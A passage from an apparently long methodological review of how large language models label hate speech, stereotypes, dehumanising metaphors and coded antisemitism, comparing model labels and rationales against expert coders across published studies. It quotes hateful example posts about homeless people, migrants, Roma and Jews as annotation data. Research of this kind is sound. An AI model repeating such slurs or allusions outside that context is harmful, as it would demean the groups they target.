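| "Homeless people are vermin." | No | No | Yes |
| "Stop funding shelters. Homeless people just drink the money." | Yes | Yes | No |
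| "The mayor is a gutless worm who closed our only shelter." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "People call the homeless lazy, but my brother had two jobs." | No | No, it rejects one | No |

Other codebooks would define some of these categories differently, for example by counting "vermin" as a stereotype too. A codebook that allows only one label per post also needs a rule for the fourth and fifth posts. HateGuard's question of whether a post is "mere criticism" has no obvious answer for either.

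### Criticism of society or of government

Ranjit, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *OATH-Frames*, tested GPT-4 on tweets from 2021 to 2023 that contained the word "homeless". They worked with social work researchers to develop nine labels for the attitudes they found, including criticism of government, criticism of society, harmful generalisations about homeless people, and comparisons of who deserves help. Experts gave more than one label to 54% of the tweets they labelled.

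Four experts wrote the guidelines and trained two more coders. Agreement among the six was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46.

The experts also used GPT-4's chain-of-thought to improve its prompt. GPT-4 had to follow each label with "because" and a reason. When a reason showed that GPT-4 had misread a definition, the experts added the relevant guideline. One tweet listed murdered children, untreated illness and people dying homeless and in debt. GPT-4 labelled it criticism of society, giving as its reason that the tweet seemed to attack public indifference. The guidelines class such lists of social problems as criticism of government, and GPT-4 changed its label after the experts added that rule to the prompt. The tweet doesn't mention the government, so a reader without the guidelines could easily have made the same mistake.

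On 280 tweets that all six experts had labelled, GPT-4's average precision was 0.39 and its recall 0.64. The results varied by label. The table scores GPT-4 against each expert in turn and takes the average, and the last column does the same for the experts themselves:

| Label | GPT-4's precision | GPT-4's recall | GPT-4's F1 | Experts' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of government | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
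| Criticism of society | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Who deserves help | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Harmful generalisation | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

GPT-4 labelled tweets as criticism of society roughly twice as often as the experts did, and it often confused this label with criticism of government. One tweet complained that migrants had vanished from the streets of El Paso overnight for somebody's photo opportunity. The experts recognised the reference to politicians' practice of clearing homeless people away before the cameras arrive, but GPT-4 missed it and applied both labels.

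The experts also found criticism of society difficult to label. Their F1 with one another was 0.43, slightly below GPT-4's score, so some of GPT-4's apparent errors must reflect disagreement among the experts.

The overall averages also understate how well GPT-4 labelled attitudes. They seem to include a tenth item, the preliminary check on whether a tweet expresses any attitude to homelessness. GPT-4's F1 on that item was 0.04. Averaging the published scores for the nine attitude labels alone gives GPT-4 a precision of 0.43, a recall of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.51, close to the experts' F1 of 0.53.

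Ranjit and colleagues then had experts check GPT-4's labels and delete the wrong ones. This took about 29 seconds per tweet, 6.5 times as fast as the 187 seconds needed to label from scratch. Average precision rose from 0.39 to 0.51, while recall fell from 0.64 to 0.60. They report that macro-F1 was three points lower than when the experts worked alone, but the preliminary check accounts for this loss as well. On the nine attitude labels, the checked labels averaged 0.57, slightly better than the experts working alone.

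That result may be slightly too favourable, since an expert who sees GPT-4's label first may accept a doubtful one. Deleting labels also can't recover anything GPT-4 missed. Recall for harmful generalisations was 0.48 both before and after the check, so a team that mainly wants to count stereotypes would still miss about half of them.

### Where criticism ends

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* studied German TikTok comments from the accounts of six political parties, and had to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. In a pilot, ten crowd workers answered a single question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.175).

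The researchers then replaced it with two questions about whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were "yes". Agreement rose to an alpha between 0.43 and 0.49 in a new group of workers. Part of the increase may come from selection, because the researchers dropped two of the eight new recruits after a test, one of them for disagreeing too much with the others.

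The two questions also helped GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. It labelled 30.2% of about 26,000 comments as hostile when asked a single question and 21.8% when asked two. Its agreement with the human labels on 1,200 comments rose from 77.3% to 84.4%, almost entirely because of fewer false alarms. On comments about welfare and economic competition, its share of hostile labels had been 29 percentage points higher than the human share, and the gap shrank to less than one point.

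Splitting the question may explain only part of the improvement, because the single-question prompt also used a broader definition. It explicitly counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, so a model that followed it would have labelled some policy criticism as hostile.

Even with two questions, the models still labelled more comments about border control as hostile than human coders did. The gap was 49 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 55 for Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper's explanation is that words about borders often occur alongside negative language, whatever the writer's position.

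A simpler explanation may be that the model is following the codebook, whose second question lists demands for stricter borders as one way of portraying immigrants negatively. Under that rule, "Close the borders now" counts as hostile, although many people would call it a policy demand. The crowd workers had the same guidelines but hardly agreed on such comments, with an alpha of 0.06 on the 13 border-control comments that several of them had labelled.

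The expert who relabelled 120 comments also distinguished criticism from hostility differently from the codebook. The expert disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29 comments, 26 of which only the model labelled hostile. Some were ambiguous comments that Qwen3.5 treated as being about immigrants. In others, the expert saw a restrictive position on immigration but no clear derogation. That distinction is sensible, but a team that wants a model to apply it has to remove the demand for stricter borders from the definition of hostility.

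A similar conflict between rules and labels affects the GermEval tweets from the right-wing extremist network. One subtask separates criticism of the government from attacks on Germany's democratic order. Ludwig and Altmann, in *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, tried four kinds of prompt on three open models, Phi-4, Command-R+ and Qwen-3, using 50 tweets for each label. They did not test GPT-4. The last column gives the average over all models and prompts:

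| Label | Definition | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Criticises the government, officials or parties, with no sign of concrete plans against the democratic order | 68% |
| Agitation | Incites others against the democratic order, for example by spreading propaganda | 54% |
| Subversion | Aims to overthrow the government by violence | 26% |
| None of these | Is not directed against the government or the democratic order | 62% |

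When the prompt gave only the definitions, the models correctly labelled 67% of criticism and 48% of agitation. Asking them to think step by step raised the figure for criticism to 77%, and adding examples raised the figure for agitation to 67%. Neither helped with subversion, which the models labelled correctly 24% to 27% of the time with every kind of prompt.

The reference labels are a likely reason. Ludwig and Altmann read the tweets labelled subversive that every model had misclassified. About 64% called for the removal of the chancellor or the governing party without advocating force. Several said that Angela Merkel, then chancellor, must go, and one of these urged people to get their family and friends to vote nationalist. These tweets don't meet the definition of subversion, which requires violence. Ludwig and Altmann treat them as borderline cases that the models judge differently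 because of their built-in concepts, but the models' answers seem to fit the written definition better than the reference labels do.

The "none of these" label caused a different misunderstanding. Half of the tweets with this label that every model got wrong called for violence, as in "Someone should shoot him!" The label is correct for this subtask because the violence wasn't clearly directed at the government, but a researcher who reused it to mean "harmless" would count calls for murder as harmless.

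The best combination of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.71 for the competition winner. The gap is only a rough guide to how far prompting fell behind, because the two scores come from different tests. Ludwig and Altmann used equal numbers of tweets for each label, whereas fewer than 1% of the training tweets were labelled subversive.

### Generalisations about groups

A stereotype can be harder to recognise than an insult because it need not sound hostile. Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, separate it from several related ideas. They built a collection of labelled sentences called StereoDetect around these distinctions. The third and fourth examples below are invented:

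| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | A generalisation about a group that a society widely accepts | "Asians are good at math" |
| Anti-stereotype | A generalisation that the society would not expect | "Football players are weak" |
| Stereotypical bias | Judging particular people by a stereotype | "She's Asian, so let her do the accounts" |
| Bias | Favouring or disfavouring people, whether or not a stereotype is involved | "I'd never hire anyone from that family" |
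| Information | A true or false statement that doesn't generalise | "Man went to the mosque" |

Older software for detecting stereotypes labelled the last sentence a stereotype, apparently because it mentions a religion. StereoDetect therefore includes many neutral sentences that name a group.

The researchers tested three open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. With prompting alone, the best F1 was 0.57 for stereotypes and 0.45 for anti-stereotypes, which the models often mistook for stereotypes or neutral statements. After fine-tuning, Google's Gemma-2-9B reached 0.90 on both. The sentences in the dataset are tidier than real posts because the researchers adapted many of them from existing tests for language models. They used GPT-4o to write some of the sentences but did not test it.

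Under this definition, a coder has to know what people in a particular society believe, since a generalisation may be common in one country and surprising in another. A content analysis can often avoid this problem by labelling every generalisation about a group, common or not. Shejole and Bhattacharyya consider generalisations easier to detect than stereotypes.

A codebook must also have a rule for writers who repeat a stereotype to reject it. In *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit comments that answer racial stereotypes with personal stories. Their prompt for finding the original stereotypes counts a claim only if the writer endorses it, which excludes quoting or refuting a stereotype. The definition covers generalisations about a racial group, anecdotes presented as typical of it, and jokes and slurs that demean it. A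 codebook with a separate label for abuse would have to move the demeaning jokes and slurs to that label.

The homelessness guidelines, by contrast, require two labels for a tweet that defends homeless people against a stereotype, one for harmful generalisations and one for solutions. A count based only on the first label therefore includes tweets that object to stereotypes. GPT-4's prompt mentioned such defences only under solutions. If GPT-4 followed the prompt, it would have left out the label for harmful generalisations, which may explain some of those it seemed to miss.

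Gunturi and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label 25,549 Reddit posts, and it found stereotypes in 14% of them. To check its labels, three people independently labelled 50 posts for stereotypes and 100 replies for whether they challenged one:

| | Agreement among people (kappa) | Claude and the majority label (kappa) | Claude and the majority label (raw agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
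| Stereotypes | 0.73 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Replies that challenge a stereotype | 0.64 | 0.72 | 86% |

These are good results, but the sample is small. With 50 posts, an observed agreement of 88% is compatible with a true rate between about 76% and 94%. The researchers also chose Claude from several models because it agreed best with the human labels, apparently on these same posts. Choosing and scoring a model on the same posts tends to overstate its agreement.

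Claude's precision on stereotypes was probably lower in the full collection than in the 50 posts, because stereotypes were rarer. They made up 14% of the full collection, while the kappa and raw agreement imply that they made up about half of the 50 posts.

General measures of toxicity are a poor substitute for a separate stereotype label. Gunturi and colleagues ran the posts through Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic a text is. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 89.9% of the posts that contained stereotypes and flagged 9.4% of the stories that challenged them. Most of the harmful generalisations about homeless people also scored below 0.5. The annotators needed to see the original post to label the Reddit replies accurately, and software that scores each comment separately doesn't have that information.

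### Milder names for racism

A model that writes its own categories may leave out the harmful ones altogether. Breazu, Schirmer and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and Thematic Analysis*, gave GPT-4 474 YouTube comments about Roma people begging in Sweden. In thematic analysis, researchers group texts by recurring ideas, often without a codebook. GPT-4 first produced 152 themes and then reduced them to five. A human researcher had already sorted the same comments into six categories, which the paper matches with GPT-4's themes:

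| Researcher's category | GPT-4's theme |
|---|---|
| Cultural racism | Cultural clash and integration challenges |
| Extreme hate speech | Polarization of public opinion |
| Populism, nativism | Economic concerns and welfare debates |
| Perceptions and stereotypes | Stereotyping and social prejudice |
| (Non)belonging | Ethnic misunderstandings and identity confusion |

Four other experts agreed that GPT-4's themes made sense and covered the relevant topics. But the themes did not show that some comments dehumanised Roma people or endorsed violence against them. "Cultural clash" could describe a neutral discussion of customs, whereas "cultural racism" means treating a group's culture as a mark of inferiority or otherness.

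The comparison was uneven because the researcher took terms such as "cultural racism" from academic work on the subject, while GPT-4 had instructions to find themes without any theory. When GPT-4 later sorted the comments into its own themes, it had no hate speech category to choose.

In a further test, GPT-4 received the researcher's categories and did use the stronger terms. One comment said that Roma people were not Romanian or Bulgarian and should be called "GYPSIES", and GPT-4 labelled it cultural racism. The experts preferred the more severe label "extreme hate speech" because of the derogatory word and the capital letters.

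GPT-4 put 51% of the comments under "None" when it used the researcher's categories, compared with 41% when it used its own themes. Breazu and colleagues suggest that the categories' provocative names may have led GPT-4 to choose "None" more often. The categories may also have been too narrow or too hard to tell apart. For example, the definition of populism includes fears about immigration and the loss of national identity, which overlap with nativism. The study doesn't report how many comments the experts would have put under "None", so it is unclear which explanation is right.

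Renaming the categories without changing their definitions would help to separate the effect of the names from that of the definitions. If GPT-4 labelled fewer comments "None" when "cultural racism" became "culture as a marker of otherness", the old name must have been causing it to choose "None" for some comments. If the share stayed the same, the researchers would have to look at the definitions.

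## Errors with metaphor, irony and coded language

Most readers would recognise "Homeless people are vermin" as abuse, although it is a metaphor. Other figurative posts are harder to label because their literal meaning is harmless, or because the writer is only repeating someone else's metaphor. A model can mislabel figurative language in at least four ways:

| Post | What it means | Possible error |
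|---|---|---|
| "Someone should give George Soros a shower" | An allusion to the gas chambers, and so a death wish | Literal reading: the model sees a remark about hygiene |
| "The charity was flooded with calls from refugees" | There were many calls | Misread idiom: the model sees dehumanising language |
| "Those people are cockroaches" | The people are less than human | Wrong label: the model notices the metaphor but labels it an ordinary insult |
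| "The president thinks immigrants are an infestation" | The writer objects to the president's metaphor | False endorsement: the model attributes the metaphor to the writer |

The posts about the charity and the cockroaches are invented. Literal readings make abuse look rarer than it is, as when GPT-4 took "Let's go Brandon" for a cheer. Misreading idioms or seeing endorsement where there is none makes abuse look more common. Irony can cause errors in either direction, since a model may miss a sarcastic insult or take a sarcastic imitation of a bigot at face value. Putting hostile posts in the wrong category changes the count for each category but not the total.

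### Metaphors about immigrants

*When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) studied US tweets that describe immigrants in terms of water, animals, vermin, parasites, commodities, war or physical pressure. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o listed the metaphorical words in each tweet and matched them to these seven concepts.

For comparison, crowd workers labelled 1,600 tweets, with about eight workers on each. Each worker received the part of the codebook covering one concept. Agreement among them (alpha) was only 0.32, compared with 0.67 for the two researchers in a pilot on 80 tweets. Mendelsohn and Budak expected the workers to disagree, because people differ in what they perceive as a metaphor. They therefore used as the reference the share of workers who saw a metaphor in a tweet, instead of a single correct label.

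The table shows how well the models separated tweets that at least 30% of the workers called metaphorical from the rest. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a model gives a metaphorical tweet a higher score than a non-metaphorical one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Concept | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Parasites | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Animals | 0.75 | 0.68 |
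| Commodities | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| War | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Physical pressure | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Vermin | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The poor result for vermin may come from the instructions. The workers' codebook listed "dirty", "diseased" and "virus" as vermin words and required a "yes" even if the language only reminded them of vermin. The models received a short description of vermin without this list and had to name specific words. GPT-4o's AUC for vermin rose to 0.71 when the researchers added a measure of how closely the whole tweet resembled stock sentences such as "They infest it."

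The models also did better on clearer cases. Across all concepts, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.68 when a tweet counted as metaphorical if at least 30% of workers saw a metaphor in it, and 0.79 when the threshold was 70%. The study has no expert labels for the 1,600 tweets, so it can't show how the models compare with trained coders.

GPT-4 Turbo probably found metaphors in many tweets where people saw none. Mendelsohn and Budak chose four fifths of the sample from tweets in which the model, given a simpler prompt, had found the relevant metaphor. The workers answered "yes" in only 35% of their judgements. Even if every "yes" was for one of those tweets, the workers would have agreed with the model only about 44% of the time. One tweet with a positive score for water said that migrant children "are shipped" to facilities, an ordinary way to say they are sent there.

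The headline "Migrant Caravan Collapses After Pressure From Trump" contains another misread idiom. It received one of the highest scores for physical pressure, a concept that covers portrayals of immigrants as a burden on the host country, although the pressure in the headline is political and comes from Trump.

Under the codebook, workers were to judge the author's language, not their stance on immigration. The tweet about the president's "infestation" remark contains a vermin metaphor, so its high score is correct under this rule. The score would be an error only if it were used to count people who dehumanise immigrants. Mendelsohn and Budak found that some of the highest-scoring tweets by liberals quoted opponents to criticise them, while others expressed sympathy for immigrants by saying that the authorities "cage them like animals". Some used the metaphor against an opponent, including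 one that called Melania Trump a "tick". A team that wants to count abuse therefore needs to ask separately whom the metaphor describes and whether the writer endorses it.

### Dehumanisation and other kinds of hate

An annotator that recognises a hostile metaphor still has to decide which label it should get. *Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can identify dehumanisation, which treats people as less than human. The test used 906 dehumanising posts from an existing collection designed to be difficult for software. The paper's revised version covers models from 2025.

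In the general test, the researchers mixed these with 906 other posts, of which 414 were hateful and 492 were not. In the harder test, all 906 of the other posts were hateful in some different way, such as insults or threats. The table gives the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini:

| Prompt | Claude, general | Claude, harder | GPT, general | GPT, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
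| No examples, yes/no answer | 68.8% | 54.2% | 50.3% | 49.5% |
| Five examples, only "blatant" counts | 83.3% | 78.4% | 50.0% | 49.2% |
| The same, with an explanation | 84.6% | 76.9% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Five examples, "blatant" and "subtle" count | 67.5% | 53.9% | 49.1% | 50.3% |

Claude's best general result was 84.6%, but a program that simply labelled every hateful post dehumanising and every other post harmless would have scored 77%. The harder test is more informative because the same program would score only 50% on it.

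The few-shot prompt for the harder test added examples, but it also replaced the answers "yes" and "no" with "blatant", "subtle" and "none". Claude's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 78.4% if "subtle" counts as "no", but was 53.9% if it counts as "yes". The extra category may have mattered more than the examples, by letting Claude label as "subtle" hateful posts that it would otherwise have called dehumanising. Offering the three answers without examples would test this.

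The published scores imply that Claude wrongly labelled about 799 of the 906 hateful posts that weren't dehumanising as dehumanising when the prompt had no examples, and about 318 when it did. With examples, missed cases rose from about 31 to 73, but false alarms were still more than four times as common. One false alarm was a threat to beat up members of a group, which is violent but doesn't deny that they are human.

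GPT's results are suspiciously close to chance. In the general test, it could have done much better just by telling hateful posts from harmless ones, and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, reached 67.4%. Matching GPT's answers to the wrong posts would produce scores like these, although nothing in the paper shows that this happened. The scores are weak evidence about GPT-4.1-mini and even weaker evidence about GPT-4.

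When choosing among five types of hate, Claude and GPT most often mistook dehumanisation for derogation. GPT did so in about a third of the dehumanising cases. The definitions make this confusion easy, because derogation covers any content that demeans or insults a group, so calling people rats fits both categories. A codebook that allows only one label should give dehumanisation priority.

Implied comparisons also caused errors. One post asked whether a dog or a member of some group was smarter and answered that dogs obviously were. The post ranked the group below an animal without calling anyone an animal. At least one of the two best models, Claude and Mistral, missed it with the zero-shot and few-shot prompts and caught it only when the prompt also required an explanation.

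Errors also varied with the target. Mistral often mislabelled other hate against gay men, Chinese people and trans people as dehumanisation, and Claude did so less often for some of the same groups. Mistral missed more dehumanisation when the targets were refugees or South Asians, and Claude missed more when they were lesbians or immigrants.

However, Saffari and colleagues divided each kind of error by the total number of posts about the group. A group with a larger share of dehumanising posts offers more chances for a miss and fewer for a false alarm. Dividing misses by the number of dehumanising posts, and false alarms by the number of other posts, would give a fairer comparison.

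### Asking about features before the verdict

A prompt can avoid some of these difficulties by asking about features of a sentence instead of asking whether it is abusive. Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025), in *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection*, tested this approach on three collections of English sentences:

- 2,221 sentences from Twitter about gay people, Jews, Muslims and women
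- 1,797 sentences with euphemistic abuse, such as "You would fit well in a brothel", or harmless counterparts
- 1,000 comparisons, such as "You look like an overfed cat", half of them abusive

For the sentences about identity groups, GPT-4 answered three questions. It decided whether the sentence describes something habitual or a single event, whether the author portrays the group as wrongdoers, and whether the author portrays them as out of step with accepted norms. A simple program then labelled the sentence abusive if it described something habitual and at least one of the other answers was "yes". The rule works like this:

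| Sentence | Habitual? | Wrongdoers? | Against norms? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lesbians pressure straight women into being lesbians all the time" | Yes | Yes | No | Abusive |
| A claim that Muslims lack basic morality | Yes | No | Yes | Abusive |
| A report that Jews criticised Miley Cyrus over a tour | No | No | Yes | Not abusive |
| "All women grapple with the voice of self-doubt in one way or another" | Yes | No | No | Not abusive |

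With ten examples for each question, this method reached a macro-F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.82 when GPT-4 labelled the sentence directly as offensive or not. Each question is narrower than an overall judgement of offensiveness, and the program combines the answers in the same way every time. Under the method's rule, a hostile generalisation also counts as offensive and a report of one event does not, whereas the direct label leaves "offensive" undefined.

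But asking whether the sentence was "hateful" also produced a macro-F1 of 0.86, so much of the advantage over the direct question may come from the word "offensive".

On the other collections, Jaremko and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to combine the features, since they had no ready-made rule. The table shows GPT-4's macro-F1 with examples in the prompt, using a trained classifier for both rows that include features:

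| Method | Identity groups | Euphemisms | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether it is offensive | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Features only | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Features and five direct verdicts | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| One crowd worker | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Using the features alone was less accurate than asking the direct question on euphemisms and comparisons. Many of the features tend to accompany abuse but also occur without it. Exaggeration, for example, appears both in "You are truly the best at doing nothing" and in sincere compliments. Adding the direct verdicts restored the lost accuracy, although this method needs labelled sentences to train the classifier.

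The identity-group rule scored only 0.78 with features that people had labelled. This doesn't support Jaremko and colleagues' further conclusion that GPT-4 can label features better than people, because the test measures how well the features predict abuse, not whether each label is right. GPT-4 might say that the author portrays a group as wrongdoers because the sentence sounds hostile, which would improve the prediction of abuse even if the label were wrong. Comparing GPT-4's feature labels directly with those of trained coders would show whether this happens.

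### How trained coders treat irony and allusion

Decoding Antisemitism, a project at the Technical University of Berlin, developed detailed rules for allusions. Its guide describes 46 antisemitic concepts, according to the Combat Antisemitism Movement's *New Open-Access Guide Offers Comprehensive Outline of Online Antisemitism Manifestations*. Becker, Blatter and Stanevich (2026), in *Decoding antisemitism online*, explain how the project's approach separates posts by the knowledge a reader needs:

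| Category | Where the meaning comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The words themselves | "Jews control the world" |
| Dependent on the thread | An earlier comment | "They control the world", after a comment about Jews |
| Implicit | Knowledge of history, culture or current events | The remark about giving Soros a shower |
| Grey zone | Several readings remain plausible | Criticism of "global elites" with no further clues |

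Coders label ambiguous comments as not antisemitic. For instance, a harsh accusation about a particular Israeli attack may echo the old claim that Jews murder children, but it may also express outrage at the event. A model without this rule could recognise the possible allusion and wrongly label the comment antisemitic.

Irony often depends on background knowledge. The phrase "Kvetching intensifies" uses a Yiddish word for complaining to mock Jews without naming them. A coder has to recognise the word and work out whom the writer is mocking, and a dictionary of slurs would not help with either. Becker, Blatter and Stanevich acknowledge that the boundary between implicit antisemitism and the grey zone is fluid even for specialists.

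Coders must also separate antisemitism from discussion of it. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023), a study of posts from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that nearly all the Telegram posts related to antisemitism supported it, whereas Twitter users often discussed it without supporting it. Mistaking discussion for support at the same rate on both platforms would therefore distort a count of antisemitic posts much more on Twitter than on Telegram. Jikeli and colleagues suggest labelling posts that report or call out antisemitism, so that software can learn to distinguish them from posts that express it.

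Definitions may help a model with allusions more than examples do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a small Llama model classify reports of antisemitic incidents. Definitions helped most with rhetoric, such as old antisemitic tropes, while examples helped most with acts such as assault. The models still had trouble with symbols and historical context. However, incident reports usually explain more than social-media posts do.

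### What GPT-5 still gets wrong

A newer model still makes several of these errors on the Persian tweets in *ParsHate*. Three native speakers labelled each tweet and recorded what form any implicit hate took. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.43 for cultural or historical references, 0.55 for sarcasm and figurative language, and 0.58 for other indirect forms. They disagreed about references mainly because they did not all recognise them, and about sarcasm because they differed on whether a tweet was hateful or merely critical.

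Only 7% of the hateful tweets were implicit, but they made up 22% of the hateful tweets that GPT-5 missed. If the test tweets had the same mix, GPT-5 was nearly four times as likely to miss an implicit case as an explicit one. Implicit tweets made up 31% of those missed by a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on the collection, so on the same assumption it was about six times as likely to miss an implicit case as an explicit one. That model found fewer than 4% of the implicit cases.

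Implicit cases made up a smaller share of GPT-5's errors than of Llama's, but this doesn't prove that GPT-5 missed fewer of them. It may have missed more explicit cases instead. Overall, GPT-5 had a macro-F1 of 0.68 without examples, against 0.79 for the fine-tuned model.

GPT-5 did use background knowledge to label some tweets. One tweet mocked "Hassan the 'key-maker'" for waving his key about. The key was a campaign symbol of Hassan Rouhani, a former president of Iran. GPT-5 correctly labelled the tweet hateful, while the fine-tuned models missed it.

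GPT-5 flagged a sarcastic remark that the Iran nuclear deal was so great "that we're still searching for its results", which the human coders considered criticism without hostility. GPT-5 appeared to recognise the negative message beneath the praise but applied the wrong label. It made the opposite error when it did not flag a tweet that listed disasters and killings before calling tomorrow as beautiful as the days "they've created for us". The coders labelled that tweet implicit hate.

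Both sarcastic tweets blame politicians by praising a bad outcome, so a codebook would need a rule that explains why only one is hateful. If the difference is that one attacks a policy and the other attacks the people in power, the prompt should include that rule and an instruction for GPT-5 to name the target before choosing a label.

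## Comparing the model's rationales with expert judgement

A prompt that makes the model name a target or quote a call to action gives reviewers something to check besides the label. The model may give a bad reason for a correct label, or a good reason for a wrong one. A review of rationales has to answer four questions:

1. Does the rationale match the reason an expert would give?
2. Does it follow the codebook?
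3. Does it support the label the model chose?
4. Did it produce the label?

A rationale can agree with the codebook but not with the expert, or the reverse. The expert in the German TikTok study, for example, didn't consider every demand for stricter borders hostile, although the codebook did. Reviewers can compare a rationale with the expert's reason, the codebook and the label, but they can't determine from reading it how the model arrived at its answer.

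Suppose that a codebook defines hate as degrading people because of where they come from, and exempts criticism of policy. The invented post "Migrants bring disease. Keep them out of our pool" is hate under this rule. A model could answer in four ways:

| Label | Reason | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | "Hate, because it portrays migrants as diseased." |
| Right | Unsound | "Hate, because it criticises immigration policy." |
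| Wrong | Sound | "Not hate. It portrays migrants as diseased, which degrades them." |
| Wrong | Unsound | "Not hate, because it gives swimmers health advice." |

The first two answers count equally towards kappa and F1, but a model that gives the second is likely to flag lawful criticism in other posts. In the third answer, the model reads the post correctly but chooses a label that contradicts its reason. A clearer answer format might fix that, but in the fourth answer the model has misread the post.

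Contradictions like the one in the third answer seem to be rare. *SMARTER* (2025), a study of toxicity detection, used GPT-4o-mini to check whether models' explanations supported their labels, and more than 96% did. One of the researchers checked 150 cases independently and almost always agreed with GPT-4o-mini (kappa = 0.92). But the fourth answer would pass this test, because its reason supports its label even though the label is wrong.

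Models can give more elaborate reasons for wrong labels than for correct ones. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations from two systems, one based on Claude and one on Llama models. When a system had misclassified a text, its explanation still read fluently but tended to include extra details to justify the label, some of them irrelevant.

### Clear explanations and correct ones

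The best-known early comparison with human explanations is *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023). The researchers gave ChatGPT 795 tweets from the *Latent Hatred* collection that people had labelled implicitly hateful. They asked it to say whether each tweet was hateful and explain its answer in one sentence. They ran each tweet three times and averaged the answers.

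ChatGPT recognised 636 of the tweets (80%) as hateful, called 146 not hateful and was undecided on 13. The test did not measure over-flagging because it contained no harmless tweets.

In one tweet, a user asked whether identitarianism, a far-right ideology, had a better future than the "alt right" label. In its three runs, ChatGPT answered "It's unclear", "Yes" and "No", with a plausible explanation each time. A reader who saw only one answer would not have known that the model could explain the other two just as plausibly.

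Crowd workers then rated explanations for 100 of the tweets on seven-point scales for clarity and informativeness. ChatGPT's explanations scored higher than the human ones for clarity (5.39 against 4.68), but the two did not differ significantly in informativeness. The human explanations were short statements of what a tweet implied, such as "non-white people are enemies", while ChatGPT wrote full sentences, and that alone could explain the difference in clarity. Neither scale measured whether an explanation was correct.

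Huang and colleagues also tested whether explanations change readers' minds. For the 159 tweets that ChatGPT had not recognised as hateful, crowd workers gave their own verdicts, scored from −1 (not hateful) to +1 (hateful):

| What the workers saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tweet only | −0.41 |
| Tweet and ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 |
| Tweet and human explanation | +0.29 |

The paper concludes that ChatGPT's explanations reinforce readers' views and calls the human ones less convincing, because their average of +0.29 is closer to zero. But the human explanations moved the average by 0.70, while ChatGPT's, which mostly matched what the workers already thought, moved it by only 0.11.

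The evidence for the smaller shift is also weak. The paper reports a t-statistic of −13.75 for it, which is too large for a difference of 0.11 on a scale like this with 159 tweets in each group. The figure would fit the much larger gap between the two kinds of explanation. If it belongs to that gap, ChatGPT's effect on the workers may have been due to chance.

The workers' initial verdicts don't prove that ChatGPT was right about these tweets either. Workers who saw only the tweet may have missed the same allusions as ChatGPT, and noticed them only after reading the human explanation. The explanation may also have swayed them without revealing anything they had missed. A panel of experts would have to judge the tweets to determine which happened.

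The bigger worry for moderators is the opposite case, where a persuasive explanation makes a harmless post look hateful. Earlier researchers had crowd workers rate both the hatefulness of tweets and the quality of GPT-3's explanations. Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024), in *Is Explanation All You Need?*, surveyed 15 AI researchers instead. The participants said how useful and trustworthy they expected a system with explanations to be, rated examples for an hour, and then answered the same questions. Their ratings fell by 48% for usefulness and 64% for trustworthiness.

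The participants complained most often about faulty logic and vagueness in the explanations, and some saw stereotypes in them. The explanations came from small open models such as Flan-T5 and Llama 2, so GPT-4 might have disappointed the participants less. The participants were experts in AI rather than in abuse, and they rated their own knowledge of abusive language at 2.47 out of 5 on average.

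They also rejected 39% of the reference explanations. The researchers had built these by putting human annotations into a fixed template that listed a post's hateful words or stated what the post implied. A list of words can be accurate without explaining much. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) argues that human explanations can't serve as a gold standard for toxicity, because people understand toxicity differently and often can't fully express their reasons.

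That objection is weaker when coders apply a codebook, because they can at least name the rule they used, as Jikeli and colleagues' coders did. If the model also had to name a rule, researchers could compare its choice with the coder's and calculate a kappa for the reasons as well as the labels.

### CHAIRA and uncivil comments

*Collaborative human-AI risk annotation* (Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues, 2025) studied how rationales change with the prompt. The team built CHAIRA, a tool in which a human coder and GPT-3.5 Turbo label comments and discuss the results. The study used 457 comments from an earlier experiment, 45% of them uncivil. The codebook named five types of incivility, including name-calling, accusations of lying and "aspersion" (disparaging an idea, plan or behaviour), and a sixth category covered everything else.

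The researchers tried four prompts on 50 of the comments, each adding something to the one before:

| Prompt | Raw agreement with the coder | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to label and explain | 66% | 0.26 |
| With definitions | 72% | 0.48 |
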